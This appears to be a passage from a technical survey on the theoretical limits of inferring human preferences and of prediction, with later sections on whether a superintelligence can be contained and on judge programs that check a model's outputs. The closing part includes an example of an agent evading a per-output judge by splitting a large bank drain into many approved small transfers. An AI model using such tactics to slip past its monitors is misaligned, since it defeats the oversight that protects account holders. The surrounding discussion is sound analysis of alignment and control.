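
A larger training set would have solved the four-object problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study a task for which even complete data are not enough.

An observer is trying to work out what a person wants. At each step the person is in some state, takes an action and moves to another state. A *policy*, $\pi$, gives the person's action in every state. A *reward function*, $R$, gives each action in each state a score from −1 to 1 and represents what the person wants. A *planner*, $p$, turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the environment and the whole policy, and has to find the pair $(p, R)$ that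 produced the policy, where $p(R) = \pi$.

A smoker might accept every cigarette but tell anyone who asks that she wants to quit. Her answers are also actions, so they are part of her policy, and an observer who knows the policy already knows how she would answer any question. At least four pairs of planner and reward function fit that policy.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the smoker |
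|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does in each state, 0 for anything else | She does exactly what she wants |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does in each state, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |
| Returns her policy for any reward function | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
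| Pursues her goals, except when a cigarette is on offer | High for staying healthy | She wants to quit but is addicted |

The policy does not favor the last explanation, though most people would choose it. The policy is consistent with every reward function. For any $R$, the planner $p$ that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$ gives $p(R) = \pi$, so the pair $(p, R)$ fits the policy.

This ambiguity is worse than some others in inferring preferences. Doubling every reward, for example, changes neither the person's choices nor their order of preference, so that ambiguity is harmless. Other ambiguities can be resolved by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. Watching an irrational person in more environments may not help, because the observer still has to decide which actions were mistakes.

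The ambiguity matters to a machine that acts on the person's behalf. For a reward function $R$, let the best available policy have value $b$, the worst $a$, and the machine's own policy $v$. If $R$ is what the person wants, the machine loses $b - v$ compared with the best policy. If the person wants the exact opposite, $-R$, it loses $v - a$. The two losses add up to $b - a$, so

$$\max(b-v,\; v-a) \ge \frac{b-a}{2}.$$

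Both $R$ and $-R$ fit the behavior, so whatever the machine does, it risks at least half of the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take a general form of this bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. The arithmetic is the same as for the red and blue balls, and it holds for any function from policies to actions.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the intended pair

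People usually get around no-free-lunch results by preferring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. No Turing machine can compute $K$ for every object, so an observer who always finds the simplest pair of planner and reward function can do something no Turing machine can.

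Let $(p, R)$ be the simplest pair that fits. From it, a program can run $p$ on $R$ to get $\pi$, build the planner that always returns $\pi$, and attach a reward of zero. The extra instructions take at most some fixed number of bits, $c$. Writing $p_\pi$ for the planner that always returns $\pi$,

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c .$$

Similar steps produce the first two pairs in the table, so all three degenerate pairs are within $c$ bits of the simplest pair. The reversed version of a pair $(p, R)$ is $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that maps each reward function to the policy $p$ produces for the negative of that function. Both pairs produce the same policy, and their complexities differ by at most $c$.

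Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that simplicity points away from the intended pair also requires that pair to be much more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue for this but call it a conjecture. An intended pair must specify the size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair must also settle questions on which people disagree. Americans and Indians explain the same behavior in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. Every such detail that the policy does not determine adds bits. The evidence makes the conjecture plausible, but it mostly concerns how much human judgments vary, which isn't quite the same as how long the shortest program would be.

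The effect of a difference in complexity depends on how the observer uses it. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit. If the intended pair needs 1,000 more bits than the empty one, it gets $2^{-1000}$ times the empty pair's weight, and no observation will change that ratio, because both pairs predict every action correctly. The reversal result is weaker, because if the two minus signs add ten bits, the same prior favors the intended pair over its reverse by about 1,000 to 1.

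Complexity also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the string 00 stands for the intended pair, and choosing the simplest pair would then select the intended one. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, those in which $c$ is small, and acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is an old open problem.

The policy fits every reward function, which limits any observer who has only the policy as data, whatever rule they use to choose a pair. The result about simplicity applies only to observers who choose the simplest pair in a reasonable language.

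Penalizing slow programs does not seem to rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann considered two measures that add a penalty for running time to the length of the programs. The empty pair still does well on both because its planner only has to run $\pi$. The greedy pair's planner would ordinarily run the policy again for every action it checks, but a planner that can read the reward function's program can recognize the pattern and run the policy just once. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch their proof, but the reasoning for the empty pair is simple enough to be convincing. An observer who prefers fast explanations would still have no reason to conclude that the smoker is addicted rather than that she wants nothing.

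### Christiano's "easy" problem

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano explicitly assumes unlimited computation. The solver has "no algorithmic limitations" and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this version easy because real systems have far less computation and information, but he thinks it remains wide open.

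Christiano argues that better prediction of behavior is not enough, because even a perfect model of a person would let a machine imitate that person "and no farther". To do better than the person, the machine needs a model of the person's mistakes to determine what to copy and what to correct. Ordinary machine learning cannot score such a model, because two models that disagree about the mistakes can predict exactly the same actions. Researchers have mostly used simple models of mistakes, in which people choose at random with a bias toward better actions. Christiano accepts that these can work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company.

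The inclusion argument doesn't show that no finite system can infer what people want, because Christiano claims only that nobody has solved the unlimited problem, which is the same sort of "can't" as in the story of the chess machine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove an impossibility, but only for an observer who makes no assumptions about the planner or the reward. Christiano's solver may make any assumptions that lead to a reasonable answer, so their theorem doesn't show that his problem has no solution.

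Armstrong and Mindermann draw a similar conclusion from the fact that people judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree. Since the theorem applies to humans too, people must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. These *normative assumptions*, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, include beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior.

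The post *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* gives the example of a company that trains a program to detect clickbait, which is roughly whatever people tend to click on but wouldn't, on reflection, want to see. Clicks don't show what people would want on reflection, so the programmers supply that judgment when they choose and label examples. This may work well, since their assumptions probably resemble the users'. According to the post, it can fail when the two differ, or when the program is given material unlike anything the programmers labelled.

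A reader objected in the comments that the problem was no worse than in other kinds of learning. If human values are simple and people are fairly good at pursuing them, then behavior reveals something about those values. The post's author replied that favoring simple explanations leads toward the conclusion that people have no preferences, and that "fairly good" skips the hard part, which is telling biases from preferences. The reader answered that the inferred values might be wrong but would at least resemble the real ones. The reader has a point, because assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want does exclude the empty and reversed pairs. But that assumption is normative, so the objection supports Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion more than it undermines it.

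Another comment raises a deeper difficulty, which is that whether a program is rational or "anti-rational" seems to depend on how someone describes it. A chess program that picks the move with the highest score can be rewritten to reverse the sign of every score and pick the lowest. If the new program runs on hardware that reads the sign of a number the other way round, the same wires carry the same signals as in the original machine. The post's author agrees that attributing a preference to an agent is an interpretation. If that is right, a reward function is unlike the color of the hidden ball, which is a definite fact even though the photograph doesn't show it. Christiano suspects that cognitive science may eventually lead to the same conclusion, that the question "wasn't well defined".

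Information from outside the policy can sometimes decide between two interpretations. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which beats anything Bob could have except four tens, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other, but she takes the same action in both cases. If Alice were a program, its code could show which interpretation is right. The version that wants money estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the version that wants to lose estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. Someone would still have to interpret the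 code, since a variable named "chance of winning" might not represent that. With the code and a correct interpretation of it, a finite observer can identify Alice's reward, which even an observer with unlimited computation can't do from the action alone.

### How many bits agreement takes

The observer in these examples only watches. Nayebi's bound on communication also limits information, but it concerns how much passes between agents that talk to each other.

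Counting the possible messages shows why more thinking time makes no difference. Suppose Alice knows a score between 0 and 99 and Bob has to learn it from her. If she sends six bits, there are only 64 possible messages, so at least two scores must share a message. Bob then has the same data for both scores and will be wrong about at least one of them, however long he thinks. Seven bits are enough because they allow 128 messages. Agents with limited computation also need at least seven bits, because unlimited agents could carry out any conversation that limited ones can.

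Nayebi's bound is of order $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits for $M$ objectives and $N$ agents, which is small for ordinary numbers of both. With ten objectives, five agents and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives about 1,700 bits before the unknown constant factor, which is less than a page of text. A million objectives would bring it to about 20 megabytes. The bound becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives is astronomical, for example if each of the $2^{100}$ situations that 100 yes-or-no features can describe has its own objective. Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable therefore depends on human values being that numerous and that hard to compress, which the theorem does not establish.

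Nayebi's figures for limited agents are much larger, but most of them describe how long one particular method takes. In this part of the work, the agents can score any given state of the world and draw samples from each other's starting beliefs. They simulate each other by building large trees of samples. For two agents with a shared prior, one objective and very loose tolerances, Nayebi calculates that imitating ideal reasoners this way takes around $10^{10^{13}}$ steps. That is an upper bound, so it shows that the method would eventually work and how long it might take. A different method might be much faster.

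Nayebi proves a lower bound for limited agents, but only for methods that use trees of samples. If two agents' priors differ by a small amount $\nu$, concentrated on a rare state, the agents need on the order of $1/\nu$ samples to find the difference. With $\nu$ around $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the number of states, this is exponential in $D$. He infers that reward hacking, in which a system scores well in ways its designers did not intend, is inevitable in large state spaces, but the proof does not establish this. Two priors that differ by $\nu$ give averages within $\nu$ of each other for any objective, so a difference this small affects agreement only if later evidence makes the rare state likely.

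What counts as agreement matters as well. In Nayebi's model, each objective $f_j$ gives every state of the world a score from 0 to 1. Agent $i$ has a prior $P^i_j$ over the states and, after the conversation, a set $\Pi^i_j$ of states that it still considers possible. Its estimate is the average score over those states according to its own prior. Two agents $i$ and $k$ agree if

$$\Pr\left(\left|\mathbb E_{P^i_j}[f_j \mid \Pi^i_j] - \mathbb E_{P^k_j}[f_j \mid \Pi^k_j]\right| \le \varepsilon_j\right) > 1-\delta_j ,$$

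and the group succeeds if this holds for every pair of agents and every objective.

The formula compares the estimates with each other, not with the true score, so a group can agree and still be wrong. It also takes the objectives as given. In Nayebi's 2025 version, an objective can be the reward function of the human in the group, which the machine does not know at first. The model doesn't include a way to identify that function from behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises before the conversation starts.

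In other respects the criterion may be stricter than a user needs. Suppose one agent values a plan at 0.6, another values it at 0.9, and both value the only alternative at 0.2. They disagree when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but both will choose the first plan. Nayebi notes that an objective can record which action is best instead of how good each one is. He leaves open whether agreeing on particular measures of risk would take less communication.

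Deference takes even less communication. If four agents adopt the fifth one's estimates for ten objectives, to the nearest hundredth, about 280 bits are enough, and the number of bits grows in proportion to the number of agents instead of its square. Nayebi's agents can't do this because each must form its estimate from its own prior, but a machine that only has to act on a person's estimates could.

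## Diagonal arguments: hard tasks built from the learners themselves

A learner can also fail on data that involve no chance and that another learner predicts perfectly. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used this fact against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal inductive logic, meaning a fixed rule for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. In Sterkenburg's account, Putnam required such a rule to eventually pick up every computable pattern and to be computable itself, since otherwise it would hardly count as a method. He proved that no rule meets both conditions.

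### A sequence that defeats its predictor

In Sterkenburg's short version of the proof, $p$ is any computable predictor that gives probabilities for the next bit. We build a sequence one bit at a time by running $p$ on the bits so far and choosing a next bit to which $p$ gives a probability of at most 1/2. Such a bit always exists because the two probabilities add up to 1. The sequence is computable because a program can run $p$ and make the choice. But $p$ never gives more than 1/2 to the bit that comes next, so it never learns the sequence.

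One frequency-based predictor assigns probability $(k+1)/(t+2)$ to the next bit being 1 after $t$ bits, of which $k$ were ones. When it assigns 0 and 1 equal probability, the construction chooses 1.

| Step | Bits so far | Probability of 1 | Next bit chosen | Probability the predictor gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
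| 4 | 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 5 | 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The sequence continues 101010... forever, a pattern that a child could spot. The predictor misses it because it only counts ones.

A second predictor could favor alternation by giving a change from the last bit a probability of $(t+1)/(t+2)$. It learns 101010..., the frequency predictor's worst case, giving the correct bits probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. It fails on 111111..., which the frequency predictor learns easily. A predictor that combines the two can learn both sequences, but the construction then produces a third sequence on which the combination fails. This is the weaker form of impossibility, in which the hard environment depends on the learner.

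The argument also applies to randomized predictors. Legg points out that a program can estimate the chance of each guess by simulating the predictor and then output the less likely bit, so the predictor does no better than coin tossing.

### A predictor outside the class

Putnam's theorem covers computable predictors only. The weighted average that Sterkenburg describes, which does learn every computable sequence, escapes it by being uncomputable. To see why it must be, let $\mu_i(x)$ be the probability that source $i$ begins with the string $x$, and give each computable source a positive weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The mixture gives $x$ the probability

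$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x) \;\ge\; w_i\,\mu_i(x).$$

A predictor's loss at each step is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the actual bit, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit and a probability of 1 gives no loss. The mixture's losses over a whole string $x$ add up to $-\log_2 \xi(x)$. If the data follow a computable sequence, one of the sources gives that sequence probability 1, and the total loss never exceeds $\log_2(1/w_i)$, where $w_i$ is that source's weight. If the weight is 1/1,024, the total loss over the infinite sequence is at most ten bits, so the mixture can give the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most ten times.

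Putnam's construction makes a computable predictor do that at every step. If the mixture were computable, the construction would produce a computable sequence on which the mixture's loss grew without limit, contradicting the bound. The construction still applies to the mixture, but the resulting sequence is uncomputable, so it is not among the environments the mixture has to handle.

The mixture is hard to compute because no program can list the computable sources. Similarly, no program can list all the programs that return a whole number for every whole-number input. Suppose one could, and let $f_i$ be the function that the $i$th program on the list computes. Then $g(x) = f_x(x)+1$ would also be computable and would return an answer for every input. But $g$ would differ from each $f_i$ at input $i$, so the list would omit every program that computes $g$.

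### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal method of prediction, which Leonid Levin later made rigorous. Sterkenburg presents it as an attempt to avoid the diagonal argument by including programs that may never return an answer. If the computation of $f_x(x)$ never finishes, neither does the computation of $f_x(x)+1$, so there is no contradiction. Listing all programs is also easy, because nobody has to determine which ones always return an answer.

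*Solomonoff induction* turns this into a predictor by using coin tosses as the input to a universal machine, one that can run any program. $M(x)$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$. An input of $\ell$ bits that makes the machine print $x$ contributes $2^{-\ell}$, so a 10-bit program adds about a thousandth and a 30-bit program about a billionth. Some inputs make the machine stop printing, so $M(x0)+M(x1)$ can be less than $M(x)$. The predicted probability of a 1 after $x$ is $M(x1)/M(x)$.

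No program computes $M$ exactly, but a program can approximate it from below by running more and more inputs for longer and longer, adding each input's contribution when its output appears. The estimates never fall, and they approach the true value. Functions that can be approximated this way, including $M$, are called *semi-computable*. $M$ is also at least a positive constant multiple of every other semi-computable function of the same kind. It therefore belongs to the class it covers, unlike the earlier mixture.

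The predictions, however, are ratios, and both the numerator and the denominator can grow. Suppose the current lower bounds are 0.02 for $M(x1)$ and 0.04 for $M(x)$, which makes the estimated probability 0.5. If the second bound rises to 0.08, the estimate falls to 0.25. If the first then rises to 0.06, the estimate rises to 0.75. The estimates eventually settle, but a later one is not guaranteed to be better than an earlier one.

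Sterkenburg proves that no other way of approximating the predictions from below works either. Suppose one did. We could then build a sequence by adding ones until the approximation confirms that the predictor gives the next 1 a probability above 1/2. This must happen, because 1111... is computable and the predictor learns every computable sequence. We then add a 0 and repeat these steps forever. The result is a computable sequence with infinitely many zeros, each of which the predictor gave a probability below 1/2. So the predictor fails to learn a computable sequence, which contradicts the assumption.

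The predictions are therefore only limit-computable. (Coherent probabilities for the statements of arithmetic can also be limit-computable, but not computable.) Allowing all limit-computable predictors does not provide a best one among them, because Putnam's original construction works against them too, given a halting oracle. Sterkenburg shows that some version of the argument succeeds at every higher level of the hierarchy of oracles.

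Anyone who uses Solomonoff induction has to stop refining the estimate at some point and make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, so Putnam's theorem applies to it.

Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard" that practical predictors could approximate. Sterkenburg objects that any computable predictor counts as an approximation, given a suitable choice of universal machine. Sterkenburg adds that every approximation loses the ability to learn all computable sequences, which was the reason for admiring the ideal. This seems right, because approximating the ideal doesn't guarantee a finite learner any particular share of its success.

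### What stops a machine from diagonalizing itself

For any list of functions, there is a diagonal function that differs from every one of them, whether or not anything can compute the functions. A contradiction follows only if a type of machine can compute the diagonal function built from machines of its own type. Ord and Kieu make this point in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, in reply to two writers who had argued roughly that solving the halting problem leads to a contradiction, so even a machine with an oracle is logically impossible.

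For example, let $f_x$ be the $x$th primitive-recursive function and define $h(x) = f_x(x)+1$. Then $h$ is not primitive recursive, but an ordinary Turing machine can compute it. Similarly, a machine with a halting oracle can compute the diagonal function for Turing machines, but not the one for machines with that same oracle.

Ord and Kieu list seven abilities that no consistent type of machine can have together, and each known type lacks at least one. The machines would have to accept codes for machines of their own type, recognize those codes, tell whether a coded machine runs forever on its own code, and work out its result if it doesn't. They would also have to change that result to a different one, choose between two courses of action, and pass the output of one machine to another.

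| Type of machine | An ability it lacks |
|---|---|
| Turing machine | Telling whether a coded machine runs forever on its own code |
| Primitive-recursive function | Working out the result of any coded member of the class |
| Accelerating Turing machine | Passing one machine's output to another |
| Neural network with arbitrary real-number weights | Accepting a code for every network of its own type |

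An accelerating Turing machine is an imaginary device that takes half a second for its first step, a quarter of a second for the next, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in one second. It can run any ordinary program and mark a chosen square on its tape if the program stops. An observer who finds the square blank after one second knows that the program never stops. The machine itself can't act on the blank square, because by then all its steps are over.

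The networks in the last row can compute every function from whole numbers to whole numbers, but there are too many of them to give each its own whole number, so no network can take an arbitrary other network as its input.

A diagonal argument against a learner requires an environment that can run the learner and output the opposite of each bit it predicts. A program can do this to any computable predictor but not to one with a halting oracle, which is why a predictor with a halting oracle can learn every computable sequence. The construction also works for outputs other than bits, and one proof that language models must hallucinate applies it to answers to questions.

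### The same argument with a time limit

If the predictor is allowed $T$ steps per bit, a program that defeats it for $n$ bits has to run it $n$ times, which takes about $nT$ steps, plus a little to reverse the answers. At a billion steps per bit, the first million bits of the predictor's worst sequence take about $10^{15}$ steps, or 12 days on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. The predictor takes the same 12 days to make its million wrong guesses.

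The hard sequence is only just beyond the learner's computing budget. A second predictor with $2T$ steps per bit could get the whole sequence right by running the learner and answering the opposite. To defeat a finite learner this way, an environment needs a copy of the learner's program and about as much computing power as the learner. A falling stone or a weather system is unlikely to contain such a copy, but a well-equipped opponent might. The same argument applies to agents that try to predict each other.

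The *time hierarchy theorem*, whose first version Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, applies this reasoning to problems with yes-or-no answers. In its usual modern form it concerns two time limits, $f(n)$ and $g(n)$, for inputs of length $n$. If

$$\frac{f(n)\log f(n)}{g(n)} \to 0,$$

and $g$ is itself easy to compute, then some problem is solvable in time of order $g(n)$ but not in time of order $f(n)$. The logarithm allows for the extra steps that one machine needs to simulate another. The hard problem takes a program's code as input, with padding so that each program appears at every sufficiently large length. To solve it, run the program on that same input until the time limit $g(n)$ and return the opposite of its answer. A program that keeps to the shorter limit finishes in time once the padding is long enough, and its answer is then wrong.

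So a machine can solve some problems in $n^3$ steps that no machine can solve in $n^2$, and this doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. Not all the problems that the theorem shows to be hard are artificial. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein used it to prove that perfect play in a version of chess on an $n$-by-$n$ board takes time exponential in $n$. Their result doesn't apply to the ordinary board, because a board of fixed size has only finitely many positions.

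### How long a good predictor's program must be

Legg used the diagonal sequence to measure how complicated a powerful predictor has to be. The program for the sequence contains the predictor's program and a fixed number of extra bits, $c$, for running it and reversing its answers. If $\omega$ is the sequence that defeats $p$, then in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program,

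$$K(\omega) \le K(p) + c .$$

Suppose that $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. Since it doesn't learn $\omega$, the complexity of $\omega$ must be greater than $n$, so $K(p) > n-c$. A short program therefore cannot be a very general predictor, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

A program only slightly longer than $n$ bits is enough. Let $h$ be the number of programs of up to $n$ bits that print forever. The predictor stores $h$ so that it can determine when to stop waiting for more programs to print. To predict bit $k+1$, it runs all the programs of up to $n$ bits side by side until $h$ of them have printed $k+1$ bits, then uses the next bit from the first one whose output matches the data so far. For $n = 1{,}000$, the predictor takes about 1,021 bits plus a constant, which is tiny by engineering standards. The obstacles are finding $h$, which no program can compute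 for every $n$, and the enormous waiting time.

We also can't rely on proof to find such predictors. Legg shows that, for large enough $n$, a consistent formal system of mathematics that can express the claim cannot prove that any specific predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. The program would need only a fixed number of bits plus about $\log_2 n$ to state $n$, but the predictor it printed would have complexity of at least about $n$, which is impossible for large $n$. Legg estimates that the limit is reached at around $n = 1{,}000$ for reasonable choices of system and machine. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The theorem allows this, since someone could still find a good predictor without being able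 to prove that it is good.

Legg also uses the inclusion argument. He writes that giving the predictors fewer resources amounts to taking a subset of them, so "all the same limitations and problems will still apply". This is correct as long as the sequences stay the same, but limiting them too can change the outcome completely. Legg proves that one small predictor learns every sequence generated by a program that, for all sufficiently large $n$, reaches the $n$th bit in fewer than $2^n$ steps. The predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps. This takes around $4^{n+1}$ steps in total, so the predictor's success is consistent with the diagonal argument. But it is impractical on a real computer, since it needs about $10^{30}$ steps by the 50th bit.

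Legg suggests that a realistic theory would have to restrict both the predictor and the source of the data, and address how quickly the predictor learns. He expects this to be a much harder problem.

### Why diagonal arguments don't settle P versus NP

The time hierarchy theorem proves that machines given enough extra time can solve problems they otherwise couldn't, but most questions about intractability are of another kind. The best known is whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some machine can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which a machine can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. Checking a proposed cipher key is quick, so if P equaled NP, a polynomial-time predictor could find the key.

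In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay explained why diagonal arguments alone cannot settle whether P equals NP. A plain diagonal argument runs a program and reverses its answer without looking at how the program works. It therefore remains valid if every machine involved gets the same oracle, a property called *relativization*. Putnam's argument relativizes too, which is why it works again at higher levels. Baker, Gill and Solovay described one oracle with which P equals NP and another with which they differ. An argument that relativizes would give the same answer with both oracles, so it can't prove either answer.

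The first oracle solves any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Trying every possible solution takes a long time but little memory, because each attempt can reuse the same memory. One question to the oracle can therefore replace the whole search.

The second oracle contains a hidden set of strings, and the problem is to decide whether the set contains any string of length $n$. One question to the oracle confirms that a given string is in the set, but there are $2^n$ candidates. Baker, Gill and Solovay chose the set by a diagonal argument. They went through the polynomial-time machines and for each one picked a length at which it couldn't examine every string. At $n = 100$, for example, a machine limited to $n^3$ steps can examine at most a million of about $10^{30}$ strings. They left out of the set every string of that length that the machine looked up. They then made the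 machine's answer wrong by adding one of the strings it hadn't examined if it answered "no", and by leaving out all strings of that length if it answered "yes".

A proof that P differs from NP would therefore have to use some fact about ordinary computation that no longer holds when machines have access to certain oracles. The diagonal argument alone gives no way to prove that searching for keys, proofs or schedules is intractable for all finite learners.

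### Halting within a limit, and for most programs

The halting problem also changes when the programs or the question are limited. Whether a program stops within $t$ steps is decidable, because one can run it for $t$ steps. There is no general way to find out much faster. If a detector always answered within $t/2$ steps, a program could run the detector on itself and do the opposite of what it predicted, stopping before step $t$ if the answer was "no" and running past step $t$ if the answer was "yes".

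A computer with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ states. If it runs for more than $2^m$ steps without stopping or receiving new input, it has repeated a state and will loop forever, so halting is decidable for physical computers. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, say that checking a finite computer takes a much bigger one. This is misleading about memory, because one can run two copies of the computation, one at double speed, and report a loop if they ever reach the same state again. That takes little more than twice the memory. The real problem is time, since even with only 100 bits of memory the search might take $2^{100}$ steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

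Another approach is to accept failure on a few programs. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) gives a fast method that decides halting for nearly all programs of one kind of Turing machine, whose tape has a left end where the head starts. As the number of states $n$ grows, the share of $n$-state programs that the method decides approaches 100%.

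The disappointing reason is that most programs with many states soon move the head off the end of the tape. In a randomly chosen program, each state that the machine enters for the first time is equally likely to send the head left or right, so the head moves at random until a state repeats. A random walk that starts next to an edge eventually goes over it. Half of all programs send the head off the tape at the first step. Programs with many states rarely repeat one early, so for large $n$, about 73% have sent the head off after seven steps and 92% after a hundred. A program whose head has fallen off never reaches its halting state, so the method counts it as not halting.

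The proof doesn't work for a tape that is endless in both directions, because the head has no edge to fall from. For that model, Hamkins and Miasnikov observe only that about 13.5% of programs contain no instruction leading to the halting state and so never halt. They leave open whether a method could decide halting for a majority of programs, and admit to finding the dependence on the type of tape unsatisfactory. They compare it to a programming language in which most strings of symbols contain syntax errors. Counting those strings as programs would make nearly all programs trivial, but wouldn't help anyone check the ones that people write.

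*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) gives a general definition of this situation. A set of whole numbers is "almost decidable" if an algorithm can decide membership throughout some decidable set of density one, meaning a set whose share of the numbers up to $N$ approaches 100% as $N$ grows. Density is a poor measure of difficulty, though. As Hamkins and Miasnikov note, one can spread out the members of any undecidable set, for example by multiplying the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on, so that its density becomes zero. The set is as hard to decide as before, but an algorithm that always answers "no" is now right nearly everywhere. A near-zero error rate over random programs is also little protection against someone who writes programs to cause errors.

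### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply the halting problem to machines far more intelligent than people. They consider a function that correctly reports, for any program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm humans. Given a program $T$ and an input $I$, they construct another program that runs $T$ on $I$ and then harms humans. This new program causes harm exactly when $T$ stops on $I$, so a perfect detector of harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

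This is a special case of a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. If some programs have a given property of behavior and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result from all programs to a single superintelligent machine by assuming that the machine can simulate a universal Turing machine and that its input, the state of the world, can contain any program. Checking one machine on all inputs is then as hard as checking all programs. The assumption is necessary because the theorem does not rule out determining whether a fixed program causes harm on a single fixed input.

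*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers likewise reason about particular programs and can write them to be easier to check. The response also notes that the original argument depends on the machine running arbitrary programs, and that designers could build one that doesn't. Even a machine that could run any program would presumably run those likely to finish and help with its work, just as a person with pencil and paper could carry out any computation but rarely picks one at random.

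Alfonseca and colleagues had considered restricting the programs but rejected the idea. They argued that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change must have a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as input, so formal verification, which works for restricted classes of programs, couldn't verify it. Their theorem doesn't support this claim about which machines would be useful. A program with access to a general-purpose language can still be proved safe if its designers limit how it uses that language.

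The result also depends on the success criterion, which requires a control strategy to block the machine when there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act otherwise. If blocking some harmless actions is acceptable, a much simpler strategy works in principle. It runs the program in isolation for a fixed time and releases the output only if the program finishes and the output passes a reliable test for harm. A program that runs too long stays blocked, even if it is harmless. The difficulty is then in building the test for harm, which the theorem assumes is available. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions might leave only "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate".

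Gumbau Mezquita (2026) later tried to answer the objection that real machines are finite. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, he claims that no algorithm can certify safety infallibly, completely and tractably over all finite hardware configurations. He relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide whether any given statement of first-order logic is true in some finite structure. Finiteness doesn't always help, because a program halts if and only if it finishes on some computer with finite memory, so a question about finite computers of every size can be equivalent to the halting problem. A question about one computer with a fixed amount of memory is decidable, although the answer may take too long to compute.

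Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, draw the opposite lesson from the same theorems. They accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI system, and propose building systems from components with proven properties so that the system always stops. Their 2024 version gives the example of a neural network that performs a fixed number of operations on an input of $L$ bits. Checking it on all $2^L$ inputs is decidable, but impractical even for small black-and-white images.

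Their easier alternative is to check each output as the network produces it. A second program, the judge, either approves the output or replaces it with a harmless default. Every output of the combined system then has the judge's approval, and one can prove this without understanding the network. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that deductive impossibilities "deny 100%-guarantees for security". That conclusion is too broad for a system like this, which does provide a complete guarantee, though only with respect to the judge's standard.

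A language model produces one piece of text at a time, and its operators can guarantee that it stops by cutting it off after a fixed length. But if an outer program keeps calling the model and acting on the results, the whole system may never stop, even though each call does. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They mention $2^{80}$ steps as a tractable limit, in contrast to the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ states of a machine with a million bits of memory. That many steps would take about 38 million years at a billion steps a second, and two weeks at a billion billion steps a second.

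They also state that a system that always stops may still be misaligned, since stopping only makes its alignment decidable. Somebody has to supply the judge, and a judge that checks outputs one at a time can miss harm that builds up over many of them. If the judge approves any bank transfer below $10,000, an agent can empty an account in a hundred approved transfers.

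## Finite learners that the theorem does not cover: randomness, hints and non-Bayesian methods

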